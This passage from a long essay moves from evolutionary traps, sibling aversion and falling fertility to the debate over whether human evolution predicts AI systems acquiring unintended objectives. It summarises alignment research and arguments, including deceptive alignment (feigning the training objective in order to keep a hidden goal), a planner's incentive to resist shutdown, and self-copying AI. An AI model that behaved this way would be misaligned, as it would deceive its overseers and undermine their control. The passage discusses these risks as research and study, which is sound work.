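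Little is known about how often populations recover. Most studies measure an animal's losses over a short period. According to the review *Ecological traps*, they have also largely compared a few neighbouring patches of habitat, which can't show whether a whole population is declining.

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) explains why animals often don't learn to avoid these traps. Some mistakes are fatal the first time. Others have consequences the animal never sees, as when a frog lays eggs in a pond that dries up after she has left. Learning can even make a trap worse. Gannets that follow fishing boats get easy meals of discarded fish, which are poor food for their chicks. The meal is rewarding to the adult, so further experience strengthens the habit. Learning can correct an animal's idea of how to get a reward, but it can't correct the reward itself when pursuing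 it no longer leads to offspring.

Selection can free a population from an evolutionary trap if there is enough time. *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance* models this for parasitoids, insects whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it. When an invasive host resists them, they can evolve either to avoid it or to overcome its defences. Fence lizards in the United States seem to be changing in response to invasive fire ants. A lizard that has never met the ants freezes when a predator approaches. This helps against birds that hunt by sight, but the ants swarm over a motionless lizard and paralyse it. A research summary on the grants database Grantome reports new behaviour and body forms in lizards from invaded areas. Some of the behaviour depends on meeting ants during life, so not all of it is evolved. A population can also become too small to survive before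 it has adapted, as *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (2002) notes.

### What sexual aversion responds to

Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so selection should favour people who avoid sex with their siblings. But nobody can see relatedness directly. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people lose sexual interest in those they grew up with, who for most of history were mainly siblings. Researchers could test this in two societies where unrelated children grew up together.

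In Israeli kibbutzim, children of about the same age used to live together in a children's house. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher reported in 1971 that of nearly 2,800 marriages among people raised this way, only 14 were between members of the same group. None of those 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together.

The fourteen marriages between peers are only 0.5% of the total, but whether that is lower than chance depends on how many partners people could choose from. If each person had 8 peers of the opposite sex and married at random among 400 people, 2% of marriages would be between peers. With 1,600 people to choose from, the figure would be 0.5%. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai published interviews with 60 people from kibbutzim in 2009 and found little sign of aversion between peers and a fair amount of attraction.

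The evidence from Taiwan is stronger because the couples had little choice. Until the mid-twentieth century, many families adopted a young girl and raised her to marry one of their sons. Anthropologists call this a minor marriage, as opposed to a major marriage, in which the bride joined the household as an adult. Arthur Wolf compared thousands of marriages of both kinds and found that couples in minor marriages had about 30% fewer children and divorced more often.

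Adopted daughters had low status and families often treated them badly, which might also have harmed their marriages. But the effect was strongest for girls adopted before the age of about three and much weaker for those adopted later, so early contact seems to matter in itself. The couples were unrelated, so their aversion prevented no inbreeding and reduced their fitness.

Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reported in 2007 that older siblings respond to another cue besides living together, namely having seen their mother care for the younger one as a baby. For them, the number of years they had lived together made little further difference. Younger siblings, who could not have seen this, relied on the years together.

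### Contraception and small families

Contraception breaks the link between sex and offspring on a much larger scale. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put global fertility at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of countries had rates below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population steady where few children die.

Having fewer children than possible doesn't necessarily reduce fitness. A bird that lays too many eggs may raise fewer chicks than one that lays a moderate number, and human parents with small families can give each child more. A couple whose two children have four children each has eight grandchildren, as many as a couple whose four children have two each.

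Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this idea in their 2012 paper *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*. They used records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. Small families did produce descendants who were more successful socially and economically. The advantage lasted across four generations and was greatest in families that were already well off. But these descendants did not have more children to make up for the small families they came from, so people with fewer children ended up with fewer later descendants.

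In many earlier societies, richer and higher-ranking people had more surviving children, so wanting rank would have helped people reproduce. In Uppsala, having fewer children raised the social standing of a person's descendants but reduced their number. Still, wealth might matter more for survival during a famine or a war at home, which the Uppsala cohort largely escaped. People who wanted large families may also have passed that wish on to their children, which would strengthen the link between number of children and number of later descendants beyond the effect of family size itself.

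Studies of DNA show that selection is still acting on people in rich countries, though slowly. Jonathan Beauchamp's *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (2016) compared the genes of Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953 with how many children they had. Genetic variants associated with more schooling were becoming rarer, at a rate equivalent to losing about 1.5 months of education per generation, but social changes increased actual schooling by much more. Iain Mathieson and colleagues (2023) found 43 regions of the genome associated with number of children or with childlessness in about 786,000 people. These associations could reflect biological fertility as well as behaviour, so they don't show that a stronger desire for children is spreading.

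Whether groups with large families replace the rest of a population depends partly on how many of their children keep the group's customs. Several readers argue in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a 2023 essay by Jacob Cannell, that such groups will take over. If 1% of a population has four surviving children per couple, everyone else has 1.6, and all the smaller group's children keep its customs, that group makes up about half of the population after five generations. If half of its children leave in each generation and have small families like everyone else, its share never rises above a sixth. But people who left would keep an inherited desire for children. How quickly fertility recovers therefore depends on how much of the difference in family size is genetic rather than cultural.

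### The dispute over how to score human evolution

Many writers on AI use human evolution as an analogy for how training might go wrong, and they disagree about what this evidence shows. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, argued in 2022 that people clearly don't maximise inclusive fitness, because they regularly trade it for other things. He asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that guided you to safe and fertile places more efficiently. He also asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by a being that spread your genes as effectively as possible. A pure fitness maximiser would accept both offers, but Soares expects most people to find the second abhorrent.

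These choices are imaginary, so they are better evidence of what people think they value than of how they behave. But real choices support the same conclusion. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue with Cannell, the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre observes that many people who could raise children use contraception, and that few men are keen to donate sperm, although it is an easy way to have many offspring. Cannell answers that some men go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay, and that some have broken the law to father children this way. TekhneMakre accepts that these men probably pursue something like fitness, but they are rare.

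Cannell thinks individuals' intentions are irrelevant. Many members of any species fail to reproduce, and a brain with limited energy could not work out how every action affects its fitness. He measures evolutionary success by the number of copies of a set of genes, and by that measure humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He argues that if intelligence tended to turn animals against their own reproduction, we should find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped breeding, and we don't.

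The missing ruins are weak evidence, because humans are the only species known to have built a civilisation. As Cannell acknowledges, anyone who asks the question must also belong to a species that hasn't died out yet. Population size is also a poor guide to what a species wants. One commenter on his essay proposes measuring success by total body mass, and notes that cattle are then more successful than humans because people breed them for food. That doesn't show whether cattle want offspring. TekhneMakre similarly argues that human numbers grew because technology made people powerful, whatever they wanted the power for. This seems partly unfair to Cannell, since one thing people wanted from medicine and farming was to keep their children alive.

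TekhneMakre's main objection is that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not their total number. For example, a gene might give its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers but, as it spreads, lower everyone's number of offspring by up to 20%. Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to everyone. Each individual then leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 offspring, and the population shrinks by 12% a generation. This is a failure by Cannell's measure, but selection produced it. Cannell replies that selection also acts on larger groups, and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread but harm the whole. TekhneMakre thinks that selection between species is far too weak to have contributed much to the design of humans.

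The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat would reject a separate score for groups, because he argues in *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures* that group selection is a by-product of individual selection when the fitness of both is compared in the same environment over the same period. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* suggests that biologists think in terms of relative shares partly because they study sexual species, in which selection on a gene depends little on how fast the species as a whole is growing. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* discusses the point that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do. That matters little to Soares's argument, which concerns the one lineage that learned to plan far ahead.

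Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI, argued in 2023 that evolution had no goal that humans could have failed to meet. Fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait in particular conditions, and those conditions can reverse. For example, some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote. Once they are common, bacteria that make only the antidote do better, because they save energy by not making the toxin. As the toxin disappears, bacteria that make neither do better still, and then toxin-makers can spread again. Selection favours opposite traits at different times and doesn't bring the bacteria closer to any final design. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports his account of fitness. It compares four definitions of fitness and concludes that all of them can measure the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness.

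TekhneMakre came to agree that evolution has no goals of its own and that it therefore makes little sense to call humans "misaligned" with it. But the original argument requires only a process that selects strongly for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another. Sotala accepts that the drives humans inherited can have different consequences in new surroundings. He objects to the stronger claim that modern humans broke sharply with their ancestors' values, since people in ancient times would have easily understood a story about healers who rid the world of a disease. One reply is that drives such as curiosity and the fear of death don't specify what to do, so they can lead to completely new behaviour once people know more. These positions are compatible, since people can keep their old motives while the effects of acting on them change completely.

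Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what one measures:

| Measure | Evidence | Result for modern humans |
|---|---|---|
| What individuals try to do | Contraception; little interest in donating sperm | Few aim at fitness, though many want children |
| Lifetime offspring | More than half of countries below 2.1 births per woman | Many people have fewer children than they could raise |
| Later descendants | Four generations in Uppsala | Small families leave fewer descendants |
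| Size of the species | About 8.2 billion people | Far more numerous than any other great ape |

Population size is the only measure that clearly favours Cannell's view, and it doesn't measure fitness. The human population has grown about eightfold since 1800. A heritable type whose share of the population halved over that time would still have four times as many members as before, even though selection was removing it.

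The human evidence comes from one species over a short time. Reliable contraception has been widespread for about sixty years, or roughly two generations. Mery and Kawecki's flies took about 15 generations to become consistently better learners, and the Nevada butterflies took more than 20 to abandon their old plant. If selection were strengthening the human desire for children, it would be too early to see much change. Cannell notes that cruder contraception is thousands of years old. That would have given selection longer to act, but it also makes it harder to explain the recent fall in fertility by contraception alone.

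There is also no comparison population that became equally rich and educated without contraception. Fertility fell while more women went to school, more families moved to cities and more children survived. Some of the fall may have happened because people can now satisfy their desire for sex without having children, and some because parents still want about the same number of surviving children and need fewer births to have them. Birth rates alone can't separate these explanations, which have very different implications for how far people's wants have diverged from fitness.

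## The analogy between evolution and the training of AI systems

Many writers on AI alignment cite human evolution as a reason to expect that training will produce AI systems with objectives nobody intended. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised fitness, yet it produced humans, who can plan for distant goals and mostly choose goals other than fitness.
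2. AI training resembles natural selection, because it scores systems on one quantity and keeps the changes that improve the score.
3. A trained system that can plan for distant goals may therefore also pursue something other than what its developers scored.

The weak version of the conclusion is that training can produce an AI system that wants something other than what it was trained for, and one clear example is enough to support it. The strong version is that this will happen by default unless developers find a way to prevent it. The analogy supports the strong version only if training resembles natural selection in whatever respect led humans to want things other than reproductive success, so the argument depends on why humans want those things.

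The first premise is about what individuals pursue, so it doesn't depend on whether humans are an evolutionary success, as *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* claims they are. Sotala suggests, in an essay alternatively titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, that human evolution might be weak evidence that AI systems would go on pursuing human values. But persistent drives wouldn't reassure developers much if they led to new behaviour, as human drives have.

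### Optimisers that training could produce

The usual vocabulary for this argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well by an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, although its designer did search. A training algorithm is an optimiser, because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. The network it produces usually isn't one, but it could be if planning helps it to score well. It would then have a learned objective of its own.

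The relation between the two objectives takes two lines to write down:

θ\* = the θ that maximises E[*T*(π(θ))]

π(θ) = the π that maximises E[*L*(π | θ)]

Given its parameters θ, the network adopts the behaviour π that best serves its learned objective *L*. Training then picks the parameters whose resulting behaviour scores best on the training objective *T*. Training therefore affects *L* only through behaviour, and two learned objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

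Suppose developers train a system to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. A system that wants to reach doors and one that wants to reach red things will both score perfectly, but they will behave differently in a maze with a blue door and a red chair. Sometimes a careful observer could tell from the training data which goal is being rewarded, but training would still not favor a system with that goal over one without it. For example, if pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes only with the light, the observer could infer that the reward is for the light. But a system that wants to press buttons will press just as often as one that wants light.

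Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways in which a learned objective could match the training objective for a while. A cleaning robot might want to sweep dusty floors, which keeps floors clean until the robot discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another might want dust in its vacuum cleaner, and clean floors only until it noticed that it could vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. A third might want as little stuff to exist as possible, and clean well because it wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. The third robot's false belief makes up for a bad want, which is the reverse of Samuelson and Swinkels' model, where wants make up for false beliefs.

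In this framework, evolution corresponds to the training algorithm and a human brain to the optimiser it produced. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that the comparison would not survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, which supports only the weak conclusion that optimisation can produce an optimiser with a proxy objective. Their reasons for expecting proxy objectives in AI systems are more general, and they use evolution mainly to illustrate them.

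One reason is that a proxy saves computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain spares the child this calculation because selection has in effect done it in advance, as it did for the forager with inherited tastes. Training could do the same for an AI system, especially if developers reward it for answering quickly.

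Another reason is the order in which abilities develop. Training adjusts each parameter according to what the others currently do, so it tends to produce abilities that are useful on their own before abilities that are useful only in combination with others. To pursue a proxy, a system must predict how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the training objective by way of the proxy, it must also predict how the proxy affects the training objective, which is useless until it can predict how to affect the proxy. Systems should therefore pursue proxies first, much as Yudkowsky's early animals wanted apples long before any animal could plan for winter. Hubinger and colleagues call the argument informal, and they allow that a system might later come to pursue the training objective itself.

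They also describe a difference that weakens the analogy. Early humans couldn't learn about DNA from anything they saw or heard, so a desire to spread it would have required an inborn model of genetics. An AI system's training data can include detailed descriptions of what its developers want, and language models are trained on many of them. The system could therefore build the intended objective out of concepts it has already learned. But a system can understand an objective without adopting it. Hubinger and colleagues worry about what they call deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the training objective and pursues it during training only so that training will leave its real objective unchanged.

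### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that some AI system will eventually master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, without needing to practice its most impressive feats. Similarly, humans reached the moon without having been selected over generations for rocket engineering. He calls this jump a "sharp left turn" and predicts that whatever had kept the system doing what its developers wanted will then stop working.

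His main evidence is that people kept their old wants even after they became able to reason about fitness. He notes that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to make fitness their goal.

Soares explains the asymmetry by comparing good reasoning to a well that systems slide into. Very different tasks reward the same ways of forming accurate beliefs and making plans, so training on any of them pushes a system towards good reasoning. But a good reasoner can have almost any objective, and nothing pushes a system as strongly towards the one its developers prefer. Whatever its objective, a capable planner also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve much once it is off. Greater ability therefore works against any training to accept shutdown.

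There is some truth to this asymmetry between beliefs and goals. A system that believes a bridge can carry ten tonnes when it can carry only five will eventually discover its error by using the bridge, but learning facts about bridges won't correct a system that wants the wrong thing. During training, though, the score is used to correct an objective that leads to bad behaviour. The asymmetry therefore matters most after training, or in situations that training never covered.

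Soares argues that abilities can jump by pointing out that humans with machines far surpass every other animal in speed, altitude and cargo capacity. He says he is summarising his position more than arguing for it, and he grants that developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee problems and adjust their methods. He also says that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because a system can learn what people approve of without being moved by it. This is consistent, but it means that few tests of today's systems could count against his view. He admits that people who are sceptical now are likely to remain so until it is too late. He says that he could change his mind if he saw a better technical understanding of intelligence, or systems that passed certain thresholds of ability without any such turn.

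Others argue that alignment should generalise further than capabilities. Judging whether an outcome is good is often easier than bringing it about, so a system might know what people would want in medicine or politics well before it could do much in either. A later review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, sets out both cases and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the system. The system's grasp of what people want is useful if they can check each step, but they have less chance to notice its aims drifting if it works and learns on its own for long periods.

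### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The analogy reached its widest audience in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter on it called "You Don't Get What You Train For". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares uses the book's example of the human taste for sweet and fatty food. He says the gap between what people wanted and what was good for them was small until they invented fast food and Oreos, and he expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to break down in a similar way.

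The book claims that the link between training and wants is complicated and hard to predict. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, it draws a comparison with genetics, in which biologists can't predict a person's behaviour from their DNA, and engineers know even less about how a model's billions of numbers produce its behaviour. To reach the conclusion in the book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares add the premises that some unwanted objectives would be hard to detect and remove, and that some would appear only after a system had reflected at length or had built other AI systems. They accept that things would be different if every problem showed up early and had an easy solution.

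An online supplement to the book answers some objections to the analogy. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer designing a machine from first principles. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that present systems are acquiring shallow drives, somewhat like a squirrel's, and that a much more intelligent system could inherit a jumble of them. Another page, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, accepts that evolution and AI training differ, but the differences make Yudkowsky and Soares more worried. They think that love and friendship evolved because human ancestors had to find mates and live in small groups. AI systems solve artificial problems and imitate text, so on this view they have no comparable reason to develop either.

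Training AI systems to imitate human text arguably points the other way. The people who wrote the text loved their friends and families, and a system that predicts their words well must learn a great deal about those relationships. Our ancestors had no comparable description of what natural selection favoured. It remains unclear how often a system that learns to predict kindness also becomes kind.

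### Which biological process corresponds to training

Much of the dispute is about the second premise. Selection adjusted genes over many generations, and each brain then learned during one life. If AI training corresponds to that learning rather than to selection, we may learn little about it from the mismatch between what selection favored and what organisms want.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) is an early statement of this objection. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as versatile as a person.) Byrnes grants that in both cases an outer process edits an inner one. When developers train a program to play Pac-Man, for example, a learning algorithm gradually changes the part that chooses moves based on the screen. But he thinks the evolutionary analogy requires more. The outer process, rather than people, must design the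 inner one, so that people don't know how the result learns, and the inner one must be intelligent without further help from the outer one. He doubts that anyone will build AGI this way.

Byrnes argues that automatic search suits some kinds of program better than others. A program that recognises trucks in photographs has to capture endless details about shapes and colours, so nobody could write it by hand, but it runs in a fraction of a second and a search can try it millions of times. Learning algorithms, by contrast, follow fairly simple principles that people can work out, and running one properly can take a supercomputer weeks. Similarly, people who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of flying machines. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the developers' code, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult to the trained system.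 In this comparison, the engineers who wrote the code take the place of evolution.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses the same comparison to explain why human abilities jumped. He assumes that a brain updates itself at least twice a second. Over a 20-year generation that makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates,

while natural selection changes the gene pool once. In most species nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies. Humans began to teach one another, and even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Pope treats one update in a brain as worth at least one generation of selection, so the figure is very rough. But it could be a thousand times too high and culture would still be a hundred times faster.

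On this account, human abilities jumped because an enormous amount of learning stopped going to waste. AI developers waste nothing comparable, since they use most of their computing power to train one large network. Researchers have tried two-level methods that resemble evolution, in which an outer search adjusts how an inner process learns. Pope mentions one that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner process as in the outer one. Later work removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same results. So he doesn't think an AI system could make a similar billionfold gain by using learning that now goes to waste.

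The usual argument pairs training with natural selection. Byrnes and Pope pair it with learning in one lifetime, and pair selection with the developers' search for better designs:

| | Natural selection | Learning in one lifetime | AI training | Developers' search for designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Frequencies of genes, which guide how brains grow | Connections in one brain | The numbers in one network | Architecture, training data, reward function |
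| How often | Once a generation | Perhaps twice a second | Tens of thousands of times or more in a run | Once per training run or project |
| Signal | Number of surviving descendants | Prediction errors and reward | Score on each batch of examples or attempts | Test results and developers' judgement |
| Foresight | None | Some, from parents and teachers | None in the algorithm, though developers choose the data and can halt the run | Developers can anticipate problems and test for them |

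Training resembles lifetime learning in what changes and in the kind of signal. It resembles selection in one respect that the table leaves out, which is the mathematics of small steps. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande showed that, under certain assumptions, the average value of a trait changes each generation by

(genetic variance of the trait) × (slope of log average fitness).

If a bird population's beak depth has a genetic variance of 0.5 mm², and log fitness rises by 0.04 for each extra millimetre, the average beak gets 0.02 mm deeper each generation, the product of those two numbers. The basic training algorithm has the same form, since it changes each number in a network by a step size multiplied by the slope of the score. This gives the second premise a mathematical basis. But selection changes genes, which must build a brain that then learns from its own experience, whereas training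 changes the finished network directly.

A trained network can also learn. If someone gives a language model a few examples of an unfamiliar task, it can often carry on the pattern without any change to its weights. Training produced this ability, and nobody designed it in detail. One could therefore compare training to evolution after all, and learning within a single session to learning within a lifetime. Byrnes acknowledges GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as an example, but he doesn't think this kind of learning is enough for AGI by itself. The more an AI system's abilities depend on what it works out during use, the better the comparison between training and evolution fits.

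### What a genome can specify

Selection's failure to build in a desire for fitness would be a bad sign for AI developers if selection had been able to do it. Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that it was not. He asks how genes could make people afraid of death. Genes can wire a reflex to a sense organ because they control where the organ's nerves go. But a child learns what death is over several years, and the neurons that come to represent it are arranged differently in every brain. To attach fear to that concept, the genes would have to specify in advance where to find it. This would be hard, since researchers struggle to locate a particular concept in a trained network even when they can inspect all its numbers.

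The genome's limited capacity makes the claim more plausible. The human genome has about three billion letters, or about six billion bits. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so even if the whole genome were used only to specify them, it would have about one bit for every 17,000 connections. Genes must therefore rely on general rules for growth and learning and on a limited number of special circuits.

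Sexual aversion between siblings fits Turner's view, since it seems to depend on simple cues, such as growing up together, rather than on relatedness itself. But the genome is less limited in specifying responses to things with a recognisable look or taste. Rhesus monkeys are predisposed to fear snakes, and flies hatch with a dislike of quinine. Turner's argument works best for highly abstract concepts such as fitness.

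Pope and Turner give their own account of where wants come from in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). They assume that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out more or less random, and that the brain learns both by predicting what it will sense next and from rewards produced by simple inborn circuits. If a baby happens to turn towards a bottle and tastes juice, the sweetness triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever brain activity had just led to the juice. After many repetitions, the sight of a bottle makes the baby reach for it. When the child later learns the layout of the house, the same cluster of learned connections, which Pope and Turner call a shard, makes the child more likely to choose plans that end in the kitchen. An adult has very many shards, each strengthened by similar past rewards and active in similar situations, and what the adult values depends on how they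 jointly influence plans.

The theory implies that reward shapes what people want but need not be what they want. Most people who have never taken heroin don't seek it out, although they know it would be extremely rewarding. They have no shard for heroin, and their shards for other things, such as their families or their work, discourage them from taking it.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that twin studies find many human values to be substantially heritable, while growing up in the same home adds surprisingly little to siblings' similarity. A defender of shard theory can answer that genes can influence a concept without specifying it. For example, a gene that made sweetness more rewarding would lead to stronger shards for juice in any home that had juice. That explains the heritability, but it also suggests that the particular sequence of events in a childhood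 matters less than one might expect from the theory. Researchers also disagree more generally about how much of the brain's design consists of learning. In an answer to *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Byrnes says that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, and contrasts this with the views of Tooby and Cosmides and of the psychologist Steven Pinker. If brains consist largely of specialised inborn mechanisms, as those three writers hold, then selection did more of the design and lifetime learning is a worse model of AI training.

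### Whether lifetime learning is a more reassuring model

Pope concludes that the mismatch between genes and wants is no evidence about AI. He argues that each modern person learns from scratch in modern surroundings, unlike an ancestral human who finished training on the savannah and then met a new world. People don't crave ice cream until they have tasted it and it has triggered a reward. Developers who rewarded an AI system for the equivalent of eating ice cream would hardly be surprised if it came to want that.

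This explanation works for ice cream but less well for contraception. An adult who already wants sex can hear about condoms for the first time and start using them the same day, without any new rewards to teach the habit. The desire formed when the person had one set of options, and it now guides their choices among a different set. Alignment researchers fear that the same thing will happen with AI systems.

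Critics of Pope often accept his comparison but argue that it leads to the same worry. If training resembles lifetime learning, then the counterpart of the training objective is the brain's reward, and people don't simply pursue that either. Some refuse drugs that would bring enormous reward, and some give up comfort for a cause. On this view, what humans value differs both from what would bring them the most reward and from what would maximise fitness. An AI system's values could likewise differ from its training objective and from what its developers intended.

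Pope and Turner regard the gap between reward and values as good news, because it means that a trained system need not become obsessed with its own score. A child rewarded for sharing can end up caring about friends. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander makes a similar point about children whose parents punish them for stealing. Most acquire at least some real aversion to theft, though a few learn only to avoid being caught. Yudkowsky answers that this depends on particular machinery in human children, and that we shouldn't expect the same lessons to work the same way on a system without it. Neither knows what that machinery is. The disagreement would be easier to settle if psychologists could explain why some punished children come to dislike stealing while others learn only to avoid being caught.

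Byrnes accepts Pope's comparison but not his optimism. He asks readers to imagine that a designer called Ev built the first humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high fitness. She gave them a good learning algorithm and sensible rewards, such as sweetness for sugar and pain for injury, and tested them on the savannah until they did well. But their descendants use birth control and play video games. Ev had foresight and chose her reward function deliberately, but her design still went wrong because the rewards were only stand-ins for what she wanted and she tested it in only one kind of world. Her testing also ended long before humans had their most powerful technology. AI developers are better placed than Ev to the extent that they can watch their systems and retrain them.

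The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Pope in October 2023. He takes Pope's account of human history seriously but thinks it supports a more general lesson. Humans became capable enough to use a new way of accumulating knowledge, and their abilities then grew much faster. A capable AI system might also find a new way, even if it isn't the same one. Pope names two possibilities, AI systems that do AI research and AI systems that seek out their own training data. He agrees that either could lead to rapid progress, but expects this progress to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance.

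Pope also thinks that existing alignment techniques would keep working through such progress. He lists eight of them alongside eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairings. He based this forecast on his knowledge of the methods rather than on experiments, which he urges researchers to run. Human engineers made all eleven advances one at a time, so they provide little evidence about a system that changes its own training data. Pope considers that the riskier of the two possibilities, because he thinks a system's values come mostly from its data.

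### Selective breeding and foresight

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy with evolution because dog breeders, unlike natural selection, have a goal in mind. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had also compared training to selective breeding in 2022. He wrote that if careful people bred humans for friendliness, the people they produced would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, and the process might plausibly fail only at abilities far beyond that range.

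Breeding for a disposition can work. Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that in a Siberian experiment that allowed only the tamest silver foxes to breed, 18% of pups actively sought human contact by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. But a caged fox has few ways to act against its keepers, so its friendliness doesn't show how it would behave if it had power over them. Critics of the comparison argue that developers can't realistically test how an AI system would behave with that much power. They add that breeders start from an animal whose nature they know and change it a little at a time, whereas a network starts from random numbers. On the other hand, developers can show a network billions of examples of what they want, while breeders can only choose among the pups that are born.

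The philosopher William MacAskill relies on differences of this kind in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argues that developers can observe a system in many environments, including ones designed to expose bad behaviour. They can also shape an individual system throughout its training and partly inspect its internal workings. And they can avoid rewarding a desire to spread or gain power, which natural selection rewards intensely. The book's defenders reply that these are claims about detecting and removing unwanted objectives, and that present methods do neither reliably. The disagreement is then about whether inspection works well enough, which is an engineering question that facts about early humans cannot answer.

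How much foresight matters also depends on who does the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich contrast blind selection with the guided selection that breeders practise. They also note that selection comes in degrees. Computer viruses are a marginal case, since the most infectious ones survive but often don't mutate. A developer who keeps only obedient systems acts like a breeder. But if AI systems could copy themselves and compete for computers without permission, the ones that copied themselves best would become common whatever anyone intended, and "natural selection" would describe the process fairly literally.

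### Whether direct evidence has replaced the analogy

In *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), the pseudonymous writer peralice goes further than Byrnes or Pope and argues for giving up the comparison altogether. It is reasonable to estimate the casualties of the next war from those of past wars, but it would be absurd to do so once the war is under way, when even poor reports from the front are better evidence. In 2005, peralice says, nobody had anything like modern AI systems to study, so a broad analogy could contribute to a best guess, but now researchers can train a system by any method they like and observe how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

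This seems right for systems that exist, but Soares and Yudkowsky are mostly worried about future systems, which can't be tested yet. Tests on current systems are still likely to be better evidence about future ones than early humans are, because the training methods will probably have more in common. However, the test results also have to be extrapolated to systems with greater abilities and more options, and humans are the only planners that have gone through a change that large.

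The essay also argues that human wants are weak evidence for a reason close to Turner's. It would have been impossible for a genome to specify an adult who reliably wanted something as abstract as fitness, so it is meaningless that selection didn't find one. A small calculation makes the point clearer. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 90% of processes like selection and training produce planners with unintended aims, and that only 30% do. Learning about humans raises the probability of the first hypothesis to

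0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%,

and the chance that the next such process goes the same way rises from 60% to 75%. That is a real change but a modest one, because it comes from a single case. If peralice is right that no genome could have done otherwise, humans would have had unintended aims under either hypothesis. The person should then stay at 60%.

Several readers disagreed with the essay in the comments. One replied to its point that evolution has no goals by saying that the training algorithm has none either, so the two don't differ in this respect. Another pointed out that human reproduction is measurable, and is much better than chance but far below what is possible. A third thought the real argument never needed evolution, because a low error in training doesn't reveal how a system achieves it, so nobody can safely infer what the system will do elsewhere without studying it further. The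 two lines from Hubinger and colleagues express the same point. On this reading, evolution is one example of the problem.

The essay accepts the weak conclusion, that a selection process can produce something with goals other than the criterion it selected for. Evolution gives much less support to the strong conclusion, because several of the likely reasons humans want what they do don't apply well to AI training. A language model can describe its developers' intentions in detail, whereas early humans had no concept of fitness. Training can also score millions of attempts, while a person has too few offspring to learn from.

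Other reasons for relying on proxies do apply to AI systems. Planning from first principles takes computation in any system, so proxies that reduce it should be useful to an AI system too. Feedback can also be scarce in AI training, though in a different form. If developers want advice that makes people's lives better over ten years, they can't wait ten years for each score, so they may reward advice that people like at the time. The proxy is then part of the training objective before the system has learned anything.

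## What trained AI systems show about the objectives that training selects

Researchers can test the conclusion of the evolutionary analogy more directly by training a system on one objective, then observing what it pursues in a new environment. The first such experiments used small networks that played video games. More recent ones use language models, which researchers can tell about their training and ask to explain their behavior, though the explanations are not always reliable.

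### Agents that ran past the coin

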